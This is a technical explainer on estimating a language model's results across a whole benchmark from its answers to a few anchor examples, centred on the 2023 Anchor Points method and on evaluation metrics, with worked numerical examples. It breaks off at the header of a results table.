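# Estimating a language model's result on every benchmark example from its answers to a few

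## The problem and how success is measured

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of examples, such as exam questions or programming tasks, and a rule for marking the answers. Running a model on the whole set gives a per-example result for each one (right or wrong, the class it chose, or its confidence in the correct class), and the average of these results is the model's full-benchmark score. Developers run the full benchmark again for each new model, and often for each new version of a prompt. They can save work by running the new model on only a few examples and using earlier models' recorded results to estimate its results on the rest.

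### The score matrix

The results fit in a table called the score matrix, which has one row per model and one column per example. Source models are earlier models whose results on every example are known, so their rows are full. The new model is called the target model. It has answered only a few examples, called anchor examples or anchors, so its row has entries only in those columns. In this small invented matrix, 1 means a right answer and 0 means a wrong one.

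| | Ex. 1 | Ex. 2 (anchor) | Ex. 3 (anchor) | Ex. 4 | Ex. 5 | Ex. 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Source B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Source C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target | ? | 1 | 0 | ? | ? | ? |

Examples 2 and 4 have the same entries in every source row, so the target's success on example 2 suggests it will also succeed on example 4. Likewise, its failure on example 3 suggests it will fail on example 6. Another approach is to compare rows. The target matches source C on both anchors, so copying the rest of C's row fills all four gaps. The Anchor Points method of 2023 works with columns. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, derives each entry from the language model's ability and the example's properties.

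The estimate assumes that the target's results on different examples are related in the same way as the sources' results. Four sources are far too few to establish those relationships. If each answer is marked only right or wrong, four sources can produce just 16 different patterns of results for an example, so any benchmark with more than 16 examples must contain some with identical patterns, whether or not the examples have anything in common. Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023), in *Anchor Points*, ask for at least ten sources and record each model's confidence in each class, which is more informative than a mark of right or wrong. In their set-up, a "model" can also be a model paired with a particular prompt. They suggest using open models that cost nothing to run locally as sources, and using the method only for targets that are closed or expensive. Each source needs to be run on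 the full benchmark only once.

### What a full run costs

The most expensive evaluations now are those in which a model acts over many steps. One example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. One run of GPT-6 Astra over the test games cost between $17,332 and $49,791, depending on the reasoning effort and the software connecting the model to the games (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Question-and-answer tests are cheaper, but their cost is no longer trivial. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, is a collection of very hard academic questions. In June, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost of running Claude Fable 5 on it at about $2,200, the highest for any model the company had evaluated.

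These costs multiply during development, because a team tuning an agent repeats the full pass after each change to the prompt or the surrounding software, perhaps dozens of times. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of one pass of a frontier model over SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, at several hundred dollars, and at more than $2,200 for the most expensive model on the multimodal sister benchmark. Some benchmarks are cheap enough that there is little point in estimating their results. Running the 40 construction-finance tasks in *CFAgentBench* (2026) five times each costs roughly $35 at the list prices of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $57 at those of Claude Opus 4.8.

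The number of calls matters as well as the price. The nine evaluations in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* contain 5,156 questions and tasks, or 6,252 attempts counting repeats. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) considers a larger suite of 200 tasks with 1,000 items each and five repeats per item, which takes a million calls to evaluate one model.

### Three goals

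Someone who has a target model's results on only some of a benchmark's examples may want to estimate its result on each remaining example, its full-benchmark score, or only its place in a ranking of models. Vivek and colleagues include all three in one problem statement and describe the per-example estimates as helpful for interpretation but not necessary for benchmarking. Much of the later work reports only the full-benchmark score.

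Perfect per-example estimates would settle the other two questions, since the score is their average and the ranking follows from the scores. But scores and rankings don't determine the per-example results. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frontier models on 100 software engineering tasks written by professional engineers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a gap too small to be statistically significant. Yet the two models' scores on individual tasks correlated at only 0.42, and on 14 tasks they differed by 40 points or more, with Opus ahead on 8 and Astra on 6. Even perfect estimates of both full-benchmark scores would not help an engineer choose between the two models for a given task.

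A method can also aim to rank models without estimating their scores. Vivek and colleagues label their methods "Exact" if the output should approximate the true score and "Corr" if it should only correlate with that score. An output of 0.6 from a "Corr" method does not mean that the target model gets 60% of the examples right.

### Agreement and cancelling errors

Agreement is the share of examples on which the estimated result equals the true one. An agreement figure means little unless it is compared with that of a simple rule. If the target gets 90 of 100 examples right, a rule that predicts "right" for every example has 90% agreement without using anchors, source models or any information about which ten examples the target fails.

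The simplest safeguard is to report the base-rate baseline, here 90%, beside the result. Another is to report a chance-corrected measure such as Cohen's kappa, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). Chance agreement is the agreement expected if the estimate's "right" marks were assigned to the same number of examples at random. Always predicting "right" gives observed and chance agreement of 90% each, so kappa is 0. A perfect estimate has a kappa of 1.

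A subtler baseline predicts a target model's result on each example from the source models' average result on that example. These averages already predict a good deal about any target, because some examples are easy or hard for nearly every model. Vivek and colleagues include this baseline and a cruder one that copies the predictions of a randomly chosen source. Neither uses any answers from the target, so only an improvement over them shows that the anchors contributed something.

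The agreement figure also depends on whether the anchors are counted and on what has to match. The anchors should be excluded because their results are already known. With 30 anchors among 100 examples, 80% agreement on the other 70 becomes 86% if the anchors count as hits. Vivek and colleagues compare the class that the target chose with the class that the method predicted for it. On a task with two classes, this is the same as comparing right with wrong. With three or more classes it is stricter, because the method can correctly predict that the target will be wrong but not which wrong class it will choose.

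High agreement does guarantee a decent full-benchmark score. If 90% of the per-example estimates are correct, the estimated score can be off by at most 10 points. The reverse guarantee fails badly, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. Take a target that gets 70 of 100 examples right, and an estimate that also marks 70 as right but mostly picks different ones:

| | Target was right | Target was wrong |
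|---|---|---|
| Estimated right | 40 | 30 |
| Estimated wrong | 30 | 0 |

If a model answers 70 of 100 examples correctly, an estimate can match its 70% score exactly while marking all 30 of its failures as right and 30 of its correct answers as wrong. The estimate then agrees with the model's actual results on only 40% of examples. Marking 70 examples as right at random would give 58% agreement on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so this estimate is worse than chance, with a kappa of about −0.43. When the estimated score is correct, the lowest possible agreement is 40% for a score of 70% and zero for a score of 50%.

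### Measures for probabilities, scores and rankings

Many methods output a probability of success or a confidence instead of a verdict. These estimates are usually scored by mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the gap between estimated and true values. If a target's true confidences on three examples are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the estimates are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, the gaps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, and the MAE is 0.13. This error is small, but the second estimate is below 0.5 while the true confidence is above it, so in a two-class task the estimate gives the wrong answer for that example. An estimate of 0.55 for a true confidence of 0.95 has a much larger error but still gives the target's answer.

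MAE has a further flaw when the true values are successes and failures: it rewards rounding forecasts to 0 or 1. If the target has an 80% chance of succeeding on an example, a forecast of 0.8 has an expected absolute error of 0.32, while an overconfident forecast of 1 has an expected error of only 0.2. The Brier score, which averages the squared gaps, avoids this. Lower scores are better, and the expected score is 0.16 for the forecast of 0.8 and 0.2 for the forecast of 1.

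MAE also often refers to an average over models. If three targets truly score 60%, 70% and 80%, and the estimates are 62%, 67% and 81%, the MAE of the full-benchmark score is 2 points. This number doesn't measure how accurate the estimates are on single examples. Whether it is a good result for scores depends on how far apart the targets' scores are. If all of them score between 68% and 72%, guessing 70% every time has an MAE of at most 2 points. The standard baseline for full-benchmark scores is the random-sample mean, the plain average of the target's results on randomly drawn examples. For a target with a true score of 70% on a large benchmark, the mean of 100 random examples has a standard error of about 4.6 points, and the mean of 30 has one of about 8.4. The random-sample mean produces no per-example estimates, so it cannot serve as the baseline for agreement.

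AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose two successes have predictions of 0.9 and 0.6, and two failures have 0.7 and 0.2. The success has the higher prediction in three of the four success-failure pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Halving all four predictions would leave the AUC unchanged because their order stays the same, even though every prediction would then be below 0.5.

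Pooling several target models can greatly inflate AUC. Suppose one model gets 90% of the examples right and another gets 10% right, and a method predicts 0.9 on every example for the first and 0.1 on every example for the second. Within each model the AUC is 0.5, counting ties as half, because the method gives every example the same estimate. When the two models are pooled, the AUC rises to 0.90 only because the method has learned which model is better. Anyone reporting an AUC for per-example estimates therefore has to state whether they computed it within models or across them.

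Calibration measures whether forecasts are at the right level, which AUC ignores. Forecasts are calibrated if, among the examples with a forecast of 0.8, about 80% turn out to be successes, and likewise for other forecast values. A common summary is the calibration error, computed by sorting examples into bins by forecast and averaging the gap between mean forecast and success rate, with each bin weighted by its size. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies this summary to models' confidence in their own work. Suppose ten examples have a forecast of 0.8 and six succeed, and ten more have a forecast of 0.3 and three succeed. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.1. A method can do well on this measure too without distinguishing between examples. If the target model gets 90 of 100 examples right, a constant forecast of 0.9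 is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5. Calibration and AUC are therefore both needed. The Brier score combines them in one number but doesn't show which of the two is at fault.

The usual measure for rankings is Kendall's rank correlation. It is the number of model pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four models form six pairs, so if the estimate reverses one of them, the correlation is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. A value of 1 means the order is perfect, and −1 means it is completely reversed. Estimates that are 20 points too low for every model still get a 1, because their order is correct. The measure also counts every reversed pair equally, whether the two models are nearly tied or far apart.

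Ties of this kind are common, and they make the true ranking doubtful. Qwen 3.8 Max, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.6 scored 33.5%, 32.5% and 32.2% in the experiment by Vrdoljak and colleagues, who could not separate them statistically. They also point to another coding leaderboard on which four models lie within 0.9 points. An estimator with an MAE of 2 points is unlikely to order those four correctly. Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found that 12 of 15 neighbouring pairs on a code leaderboard were statistically unresolved. Another sample of questions might reverse the order of such closely scored models, so failing to reproduce that order does not show that an estimate is poor.

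### The ceiling set by random answers

The target's true result on an example, treated as fixed so far, often varies between runs because language models usually sample their answers. Suppose a model solves each example of a benchmark with probability 0.8. The best fixed prediction is "right" for every example, which matches a run on 80% of the examples on average. No method can be expected to do better, because the remaining variation is due to chance. Running the entire benchmark and using the results to predict a second run does worse, matching 68% on average, because two runs agree on an example only if both succeed (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both fail (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04).

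If a model succeeds on an example with probability p, two runs agree on it with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the best fixed prediction is correct with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The accuracy ceiling for a benchmark is the average of that larger value over its examples. If half the examples are certain successes and the rest have p = 0.8, the ceiling is 90%. When every example has p = 0.8, even a method that knows the probabilities exactly can expect a Brier score no better than 0.16 and an AUC no higher than 0.5.

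Rabanser and colleagues measure repeatability with (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the observed success rate on a task. This score is 0 for a coin flip, 0.36 at p = 0.8, and 1 for a result that never changes. With few runs it is too high on average. For a true coin flip and five runs, its expected value is 0.2. They ran 15 models five times per task on two benchmarks for agents, one of general assistance and one of customer service, and found low consistency across all the models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The temperature, which controls random sampling, was set to zero for every model that allowed it, but rounding in parallel arithmetic and changes in server load are enough to change a long sequence of actions.

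The most recent detailed figures come from Vrdoljak and colleagues, who ran each of their seven models five times per task in October 2026. Their counts of tasks with full credit on at least one run and on all five runs give this breakdown:

| Model | No run with full credit | Some runs | All five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53 | 38 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64 | 21 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 75 | 24 | 1 |
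| Gemini 3.8 Flash (99 tasks) | 90 | 8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 96 | 4 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the same outcome in all five runs on 62 of 100 tasks. It fully solved 47 tasks at least once, but only 9 of them in every run. The weaker models look more consistent, mainly because they almost never get full credit, which is the base-rate problem again.

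These counts give a rough idea of how much a prediction method could improve on simple guessing. Opus earned full credit on 26.6% of its runs, so a rule that always predicts "no full credit" matches 73.4% of them. A rule that knows the majority outcome of the five runs on each task would match between 85% and 92%, but this overstates how well it would predict new runs, since it picks its answer after seeing the results. A method that reached 84% agreement on single runs of this model would be close to the limit. The engineers chose these tasks because current models find them difficult, and success rates near the middle, where repeated runs disagree most, may be rarer on other benchmarks.

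Other measurements differ widely. In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests locally run models on particle physics software, 231 of 280 combinations of model and task (82.5%) kept the same pass or fail outcome over five runs. On *CFAgentBench*, DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded on 67% of tasks in a single attempt, but on only 38% if all five attempts had to succeed. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports a rerun of four model configurations on paraphrased school mathematics problems with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next word. Only 1.2% to 2.3% of the outcomes changed. Randomness therefore hardly limits agreement for short answers from small models under greedy decoding, but it may be the main limit for long agentic tasks.

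This problem affects averages much less. Claude Fable 5.1 was the least consistent of the seven coding models on single tasks, but its full-benchmark score was the most stable from run to run, with an interval of ±0.4 points, because its variations on different tasks cancelled out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this prediction noise, which comes from drawing a new answer to the same question, from data noise, which comes from having a finite sample of questions. Data noise tends to be larger when a score is meant to generalise to new questions. Zhou calculates that repeated runs could narrow the confidence interval on one code benchmark by at most 23%. Repeated runs improve a per-example estimate much more, because they replace a single draw with an estimate of the underlying success rate.

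One could fill the score matrix with such success rates instead of single outcomes, but this would take several times as many model runs. Evaluators often sample only one answer per question. Artificial Analysis, for example, asks each of the 4,000 questions in its two largest index evaluations once. In a matrix built from those records, random variation would affect every row, including the source models' rows, and would affect the anchors as much as the other examples.

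## Anchor Points, 2023: choosing the examples and fitting the predictor

The Anchor Points method depends on a regularity that Vivek and colleagues found in language models' confidences. Take two examples from a benchmark and look up the probability that each of many models gave to the correct class on each. For many pairs of examples, the models with high confidence on the first also have high confidence on the second, and a plot with one dot per model comes close to a straight line. If f(x) is a model's confidence in the correct class on example x, then

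f(x₂) ≈ w · f(x₁) + b

with the same slope w and intercept b for every model. The source models supply the dots for drawing the line. The target model then has to answer only x₁, and the line gives an estimate of its confidence on x₂.

### From test sets to single examples

Miller, Taori and colleagues set a precedent for whole test sets in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), which compared image classifiers' accuracy on data like their training data with their accuracy on data from a different source. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they plotted accuracy on the original test set against accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected imitation. After they stretched both axes to spread out accuracies near 0 and 1, a straight line accounted for 99.7% of the variance (R²).

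The pattern had exceptions. On images of tissue samples, models with 95% accuracy on the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on a new hospital. On wildlife photographs, models pretrained on a large image collection followed a different line from models trained from scratch. A line fitted to one kind of model can therefore be wrong for another, whether it relates accuracy on two datasets or results on two single examples.

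Linear relationships between single examples are also more surprising than those between averages over thousands of images, because averaging smooths out the random variation in each answer. Earlier research had found that retraining the same language model with a different random seed changes its answers to single examples haphazardly. In *Can BERT Tell Me What GPT-3.5 Will Say?*, a companion report on the method, Vivek argues that the two findings are compatible because the correlations are absent among retrained copies of one model and become obvious only among different models. If so, anchors can reveal how a target differs from other models, but not how random variation will affect its answers.

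### The evidence for correlated confidences

Vivek and colleagues tested 87 model-prompt pairs on six tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Twenty-seven were BERT-type models, which they fine-tuned on each task. The other 60 came from 20 generative models, from GPT-2 to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, each with three prompts and no task training. For the generative models, they rescaled the probabilities of the possible answers to add up to 1.

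Anchor Points then measured how far the resulting score matrices could be compressed. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of columns from which every column can be built as a weighted sum. With 87 rows, the rank could be as high as 87. If it is 2, two numbers per model and two weights per example reproduce the whole matrix. Real matrices never fit a low rank exactly, so the table gives approximate ranks, at which the average error in a single confidence was between 0.08 and 0.1.

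| Task | What the model has to decide | Rank, all 87 pairs | Rank, 15 OpenAI pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is a film review positive or negative? | 2 | 3 |
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 2 | 3 |
| QQP | Are two questions duplicates? | 3 | 4 |
| MNLI | Does a sentence follow, conflict or neither? | 3 | 4 |
| QNLI | Does a passage answer a question? | 3 | 7 |
| MRPC | Are two sentences paraphrases? | 7 | 7 |

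The ranks for all 87 pairs are very low, but a new model is harder to predict than they suggest, because the compression used every entry of the matrix, whereas a target model's row is nearly empty. The ranks in the OpenAI column are less impressive, since a matrix with 15 rows can have a rank of at most 15, and on two tasks these models needed a rank of 7. On QNLI, the 15 OpenAI pairs needed a higher rank than all 87 pairs together. This is possible because the OpenAI pairs make up only 17% of the full matrix, so an approximation can fit them badly and still have a small average error.

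Low rank also doesn't guarantee the straight-line relationships between examples that the method needs. If every column is a multiple of one shared column plus a constant, the rank is at most 2, and one anchor is enough to predict the other columns. At rank 3 or more, some examples depend on a mixture of two or more patterns that no single anchor can capture.

Much of the correlation may arise because some models are better than others. A model good at judging film reviews will be more confident on most of them. Among 50 randomly chosen SST-2 examples, nearly all pairs had a positive correlation. The exceptions involved an ambiguous remark, labelled positive, about two film characters, in which the writer says the feeling might be closer to pity. Prompted models that did well on other examples tended to be less confident on this one, while the fine-tuned BERT models showed no trend. Vivek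 and colleagues found that negative trends carry over to new models less reliably than positive ones. They suggest that negative trends arise because some models can't get both examples right, a weakness that stronger models don't share.

More recent records show similar structure, although how similar two examples look depends on the measure. *SparseEval* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) coded right answers as 1 and wrong ones as −1, compared examples by the cosine similarity of their results across models, and found large blocks of similar examples. The blocks were weaker on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. But cosine similarity can be high just because both examples are easy. Suppose 90% of models solve each of two examples, and success on one is independent of success on the other. The results match for 82% of models, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.64, while the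 Pearson correlation is 0. An anchor is useful for telling models apart only if its results correlate with those of the examples it represents.

### Choosing the anchors

The procedure starts by converting each source model's confidence p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), also called the logit. A confidence of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.88 becomes about 2, and 0.12 becomes about −2. Without this step, a straight line can give confidences below 0 or above 1. For instance, a line through the points (0.5, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.9) gives 1.1 for a model whose confidence on the anchor is 0.9. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and converting them back always gives a value between 0 and 1.

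The conversion fails for a record of right and wrong answers, because the log-odds of 1 and 0 are infinite. The original method therefore works only for models that reveal their class probabilities. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that closed-weight models don't reveal them, and that answers to safety tests may not fall into fixed classes. The paper adapts the anchor selection to plain scores. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024), inspired by Anchor Points, had already clustered examples by right-or-wrong records.

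The method then calculates the Pearson correlation between every two examples across the source models. The correlation is 1 if the log-odds on the two examples lie exactly on a rising line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line. A task with 6,000 examples has about 18 million pairs, and Vivek and colleagues acknowledge that calculating all the correlations becomes a problem for huge datasets.

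With few source models, some high correlations arise by chance. If ten sources had unrelated, normally distributed log-odds on two examples, the correlation would exceed 0.8 about once in 370 pairs. An SST-2 example can be paired with 871 others, so two or three of its correlations would exceed 0.8 by chance. Vivek and colleagues argue that chance correlations are uncommon in their data, because strongly correlated pairs usually have a slope near 1 and an intercept near 0, even with ten sources.

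The distance between two examples is one minus their correlation. It is 0 for a perfect rising line, 1 for no correlation and 2 for a perfect falling line. Examples with a strong negative correlation are therefore the farthest apart, even though that correlation would be as useful as a strong positive one for fitting the sources. This is reasonable given the finding that negative trends transfer badly.

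An algorithm called K-medoids then picks a chosen number B of anchors, a₁ to a_B, so as to minimise the total distance between examples and their anchors:

Σᵢ Σ_{x in Qᵢ} [1 − corr(aᵢ, x)]

Here Qᵢ is the cluster of anchor aᵢ, the set of examples that correlate more strongly with aᵢ than with any other anchor. There are more than 10⁵⁵ ways to choose 30 anchors from the 872 examples of SST-2, too many to check, so Vivek and colleagues use a search procedure named Partitioning Around Medoids. It first adds anchors one at a time, always taking the example that lowers the total most. It then repeatedly makes the swap between an anchor and a non-anchor that lowers the total most, until no swap lowers it further. The resulting set is usually good but may not be the best possible.

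A medoid is the member of a cluster with the smallest total distance to the others, so it is always a real example that an evaluator can give to the target model. The better-known K-means algorithm represents a cluster by the average of its members, which here would be a column of confidences that belongs to no actual question. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), which adapts the method to audio models, still uses K-means, because the standard software makes it easy to give each task equal weight, and then replaces each average with the nearest real example.

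Anchor Points selects its examples from scratch for each number of anchors. As *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* notes, the best 20 anchors need not be among the best 30, so an evaluator who wants to extend a small test may have to run the target on mostly new examples. Adding anchors also doesn't always reduce the error. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the MAE of Anchor Points' estimates of full-benchmark scores on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 2.3 points with 80 anchors to 10.6 with 100. The MAE did not jump like this on two other benchmarks, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA.

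#### Data without labels

Without labels, the correct class is unknown, so the models' confidence in it can't be compared between examples. Vivek and colleagues suggest calculating a correlation for each class and averaging them. For sentiment, that means correlating the models' confidence in "positive" on one review with their confidence in "positive" on another, doing the same for "negative", and averaging the two correlations.

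With two classes, the averaging changes nothing, because the log-odds of "negative" are those of "positive" with the sign reversed, so both classes give the same correlation. But that correlation can have the opposite sign to the one in the labelled version. If one review is truly positive and the other truly negative, switching from confidence in the correct class to confidence in "positive" reverses the sign of the log-odds for only one review, so a correlation of 0.8 becomes −0.8. Two reviews with different labels that would share an anchor in the labelled version may therefore end up far apart in the unlabelled one. The paper's pseudocode for fitting the predictor uses the class-averaged version throughout.

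### Fitting the lines

Once the anchors are chosen, the method fits a separate line for every other example, which makes 842 lines for SST-2 with 30 anchors. Each line is an ordinary least-squares regression that predicts the log-odds on the example from the log-odds on its anchor. Each source model contributes one point to the fit, so with ten source models, each line is fitted to ten points.

The paper's main text and the pseudocode in Vivek's companion report assign each example to the anchor with the highest correlation. The paper's pseudocode instead picks the anchor whose line leaves the smallest residual. If the residual is the sum of squared errors, it is proportional to 1 − r² for a given example, where r is the correlation, so the two rules nearly always agree. They differ only if a negative correlation is stronger than every positive one. The highest-correlation rule is safer then,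 because negative trends transfer badly.

Using a single anchor for each example ignores any information the other anchors could add, but it keeps the fit manageable. With ten sources and 30 anchors, an unrestricted regression on all the anchors could fit the sources perfectly in infinitely many ways. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) later improved estimates of full-benchmark scores with kernel ridge regression, which avoids this problem by penalising complicated fits.

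To estimate a target's results, an evaluator runs it on the anchors, converts its confidences to log-odds, applies the fitted lines and converts the outputs back into confidences. The published version fits a line for each class and predicts the class with the highest estimated probability. The probabilities add up to 1 in a two-class task, where the two lines mirror each other, but may not with three classes. The evaluator can also combine the per-example estimates into accuracy or any other measure for the full benchmark. With ten anchors and ten sources, the predicted class matched the true one on about 80% of examples, averaged over targets and tasks.

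### A worked example

Suppose five source models, A to E, have answered four examples of a two-class task. The table gives made-up values for each model's confidence in the correct class, with log-odds in brackets.

| | Ex. 1 | Ex. 2 | Ex. 3 | Ex. 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0.50 (0) | 0.12 (−2) | 0.12 (−2) | 0.50 (0) |
| Source B | 0.62 (0.5) | 0.27 (−1) | 0.05 (−3) | 0.73 (1) |
| Source C | 0.73 (1) | 0.50 (0) | 0.27 (−1) | 0.12 (−2) |
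| Source D | 0.88 (2) | 0.73 (1) | 0.50 (0) | 0.27 (−1) |
| Source E | 0.82 (1.5) | 0.88 (2) | 0.73 (1) | 0.88 (2) |

These are the correlations between the log-odds, and the total distance from each example to the other three:

| | Ex. 1 | Ex. 2 | Ex. 3 | Ex. 4 | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex. 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 1.4 |
| Ex. 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Ex. 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
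| Ex. 4 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 2.8 |

The distances from example 2, for instance, are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Their sum, 1.0, is the smallest, so example 2 becomes the anchor.

For the line that predicts example 3 from the anchor, example 2, the mean log-odds are 0 on the anchor and −1 on example 3. The products of the deviations from these means are 2, 2, 0, 1 and 4, which add up to 9. The squared deviations on the anchor add up to 10, so the slope is 9 / 10 = 0.9 and the intercept is −1 − 0.9 × 0 = −1. The same calculation gives a slope of 0.45 and an intercept of 1 for example 1, and a slope of 0.2 and an intercept of 0 for example 4.

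Now the target model answers example 2 with a confidence of 0.88, or log-odds of 2. The estimates, beside invented true values, are:

| | Estimated log-odds | Estimated confidence | True confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex. 1 | 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.9 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Ex. 3 | −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Ex. 4 | 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The first two estimates are close. The third is on the wrong side of 0.5, so agreement on the three unanswered examples is two out of three. The anchor's correlation with example 4 is only 0.2, so it accounts for just 4% of the variance there (0.2² = 0.04), and the line returns little more than the sources' average. The evaluator can't tell from the output that this estimate is weaker than the others without also looking at the correlations.

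With two anchors, the best choice is examples 2 and 4. The target then answers example 4 directly, and the other two estimates stay the same.

### The weighted score

For someone who wants only to rank models, Vivek and colleagues offer a simpler calculation that needs no fitted lines. The Anchor Point Weighted score is an average of the target's confidences on the anchors, in which each anchor counts in proportion to the size of its cluster:

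score = (1/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ| · f(aᵢ)

where n is the number of examples in the benchmark and |Qᵢ| is the number in the cluster of anchor aᵢ, including the anchor. In the worked example with two anchors, example 2 represents three examples and example 4 only itself. The target's score is 0.75 × 0.88 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.71, and its true mean confidence is 0.68. Applied to the sources, the score gives the right order by mean confidence except for B and C, whose means are nearly equal at 0.42 and 0.40.

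The score makes a weaker assumption than the predictor because it never uses the slopes and intercepts. For instance, the sources' log-odds on some example might always be 1 above those on the anchor, while for a new family of targets they are always 1 below. For a target with a confidence of 0.73 on the anchor, the predictor would estimate 0.88 on that example, but the true value would be 0.50. Within the new family, higher confidence on the anchor still goes with higher confidence on the example, so the ranking is still correct. The ranking may be wrong if it includes both old and new models, since they follow different lines.

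In a small case from SST-2, three reviews served as anchors, with weights of 0.47, 0.48 and 0.05. The first was clearly positive and easy for most models, the second was moderately difficult, and the third was hard. The weighted score from these reviews ranked two randomly chosen models correctly 84% of the time, compared with 67% for three random reviews. These percentages measure ranking accuracy, and the score doesn't estimate a model's result on any of the other 869 reviews.

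Even with every example as an anchor, the weighted score would not rank models perfectly by accuracy, because it would equal a model's mean confidence in the correct class. In a two-class task, a model that gives the correct class a confidence of 0.6 on every example is always right but scores 0.6. A model that is completely certain on every example and right on 80% of them scores 0.8, so it ranks higher despite being less accurate.

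In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) retested anchor-based rankings with results from up to 470 models. Anchor Points did best with very few examples. Ten anchors from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, were enough to order most pairs of models whose accuracies differed by more than 4 points. When the gap was 2 points, no method using ten examples ordered the models correctly more than 65% of the time. Separating such close models required several hundred examples, and with that many, random selection was competitive.

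### Maps, and why similar wording is a poor guide

The distances used to choose anchors can also be used to map the benchmark. An Anchor Point Map places examples near each other if the source models' confidences on them are strongly correlated. To make one, Vivek and colleagues turn the distances into coordinates in many dimensions, then reduce these to two with a projection method called UMAP. The positions depend only on the source models. Colouring each point by the target's estimated confidence shows where the target is probably weak.

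On one such map of 1,000 QQP examples, deberta-v3-base, a fine-tuned BERT-type model, was stronger overall than text-davinci-003 but failed in a region of non-duplicate questions where text-davinci-003 was mostly right. The map used the same 30 anchors for both models.

Examples could instead be grouped by their text, which requires no source models. Vivek and colleagues tested this on six MMLU subjects, using correlations calculated from 14 language models to find each question's nearest neighbours. High school physics and college physics shared more vocabulary than any other two subjects, with an overlap of 21%, yet questions from one were often not among the nearest neighbours of questions from the other. About 60% of the ten nearest neighbours of a high school physics question were also from high school physics. For college chemistry, a neighbour was as likely to be a clinical knowledge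 question as another college chemistry question.

One plausible explanation is that physics questions at the two levels require different abilities even when they mention the same forces and circuits. A model may know the school formulas and still fail at the longer derivations. But shared vocabulary is a crude measure of meaning, and correlations across 14 models are noisy, so this finding alone does not rule out better measures of text similarity.

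In the ranking experiments, Vivek and colleagues also tested choosing examples by text similarity. They applied K-medoids to sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and weighted the selected examples by cluster size. They summarised ranking quality over 1 to 30 examples on a scale where 1 is perfect. On GLUE, the embedding method averaged 0.33, well below random selection at 0.53, while the Anchor Point Weighted score reached 0.61. On the six MMLU subjects, with only seven target models, the embedding method averaged 0.41, slightly better than random selection at 0.38, and the weighted score reached 0.45. Vivek and colleagues suggest that text similarity may be more useful for questions that depend on factual knowledge, but a newer embedding model, tested on the same questions in the same way, averaged only 0.26.

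## How closely the 2023 estimates matched the true answers

In the best-known result from *Anchor Points*, Vivek and colleagues ran Falcon-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 30 of the 872 film reviews in SST-2. They then used lines fitted to 60 source models to estimate its confidence in the correct class on the other 842 reviews. The mean absolute error was 0.09, and the estimated class matched Falcon-7B's choice on 92% of those reviews.

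The conditions favored the method. The 60 sources were more than two-thirds of the study's 87 model-prompt pairs, and each generative model supplied three pairs, one for each prompt. The target was Falcon-7B with its third prompt. If the sources were drawn at random from the other 86 pairs, there was a 91% chance that they included Falcon-7B with at least one of its other prompts. The paper doesn't report Falcon-7B's accuracy, so the 92% can't be compared with a base rate.

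Three more cases with 60 sources come from QQP, the task of spotting duplicate questions:

| Target | Task | MAE of confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
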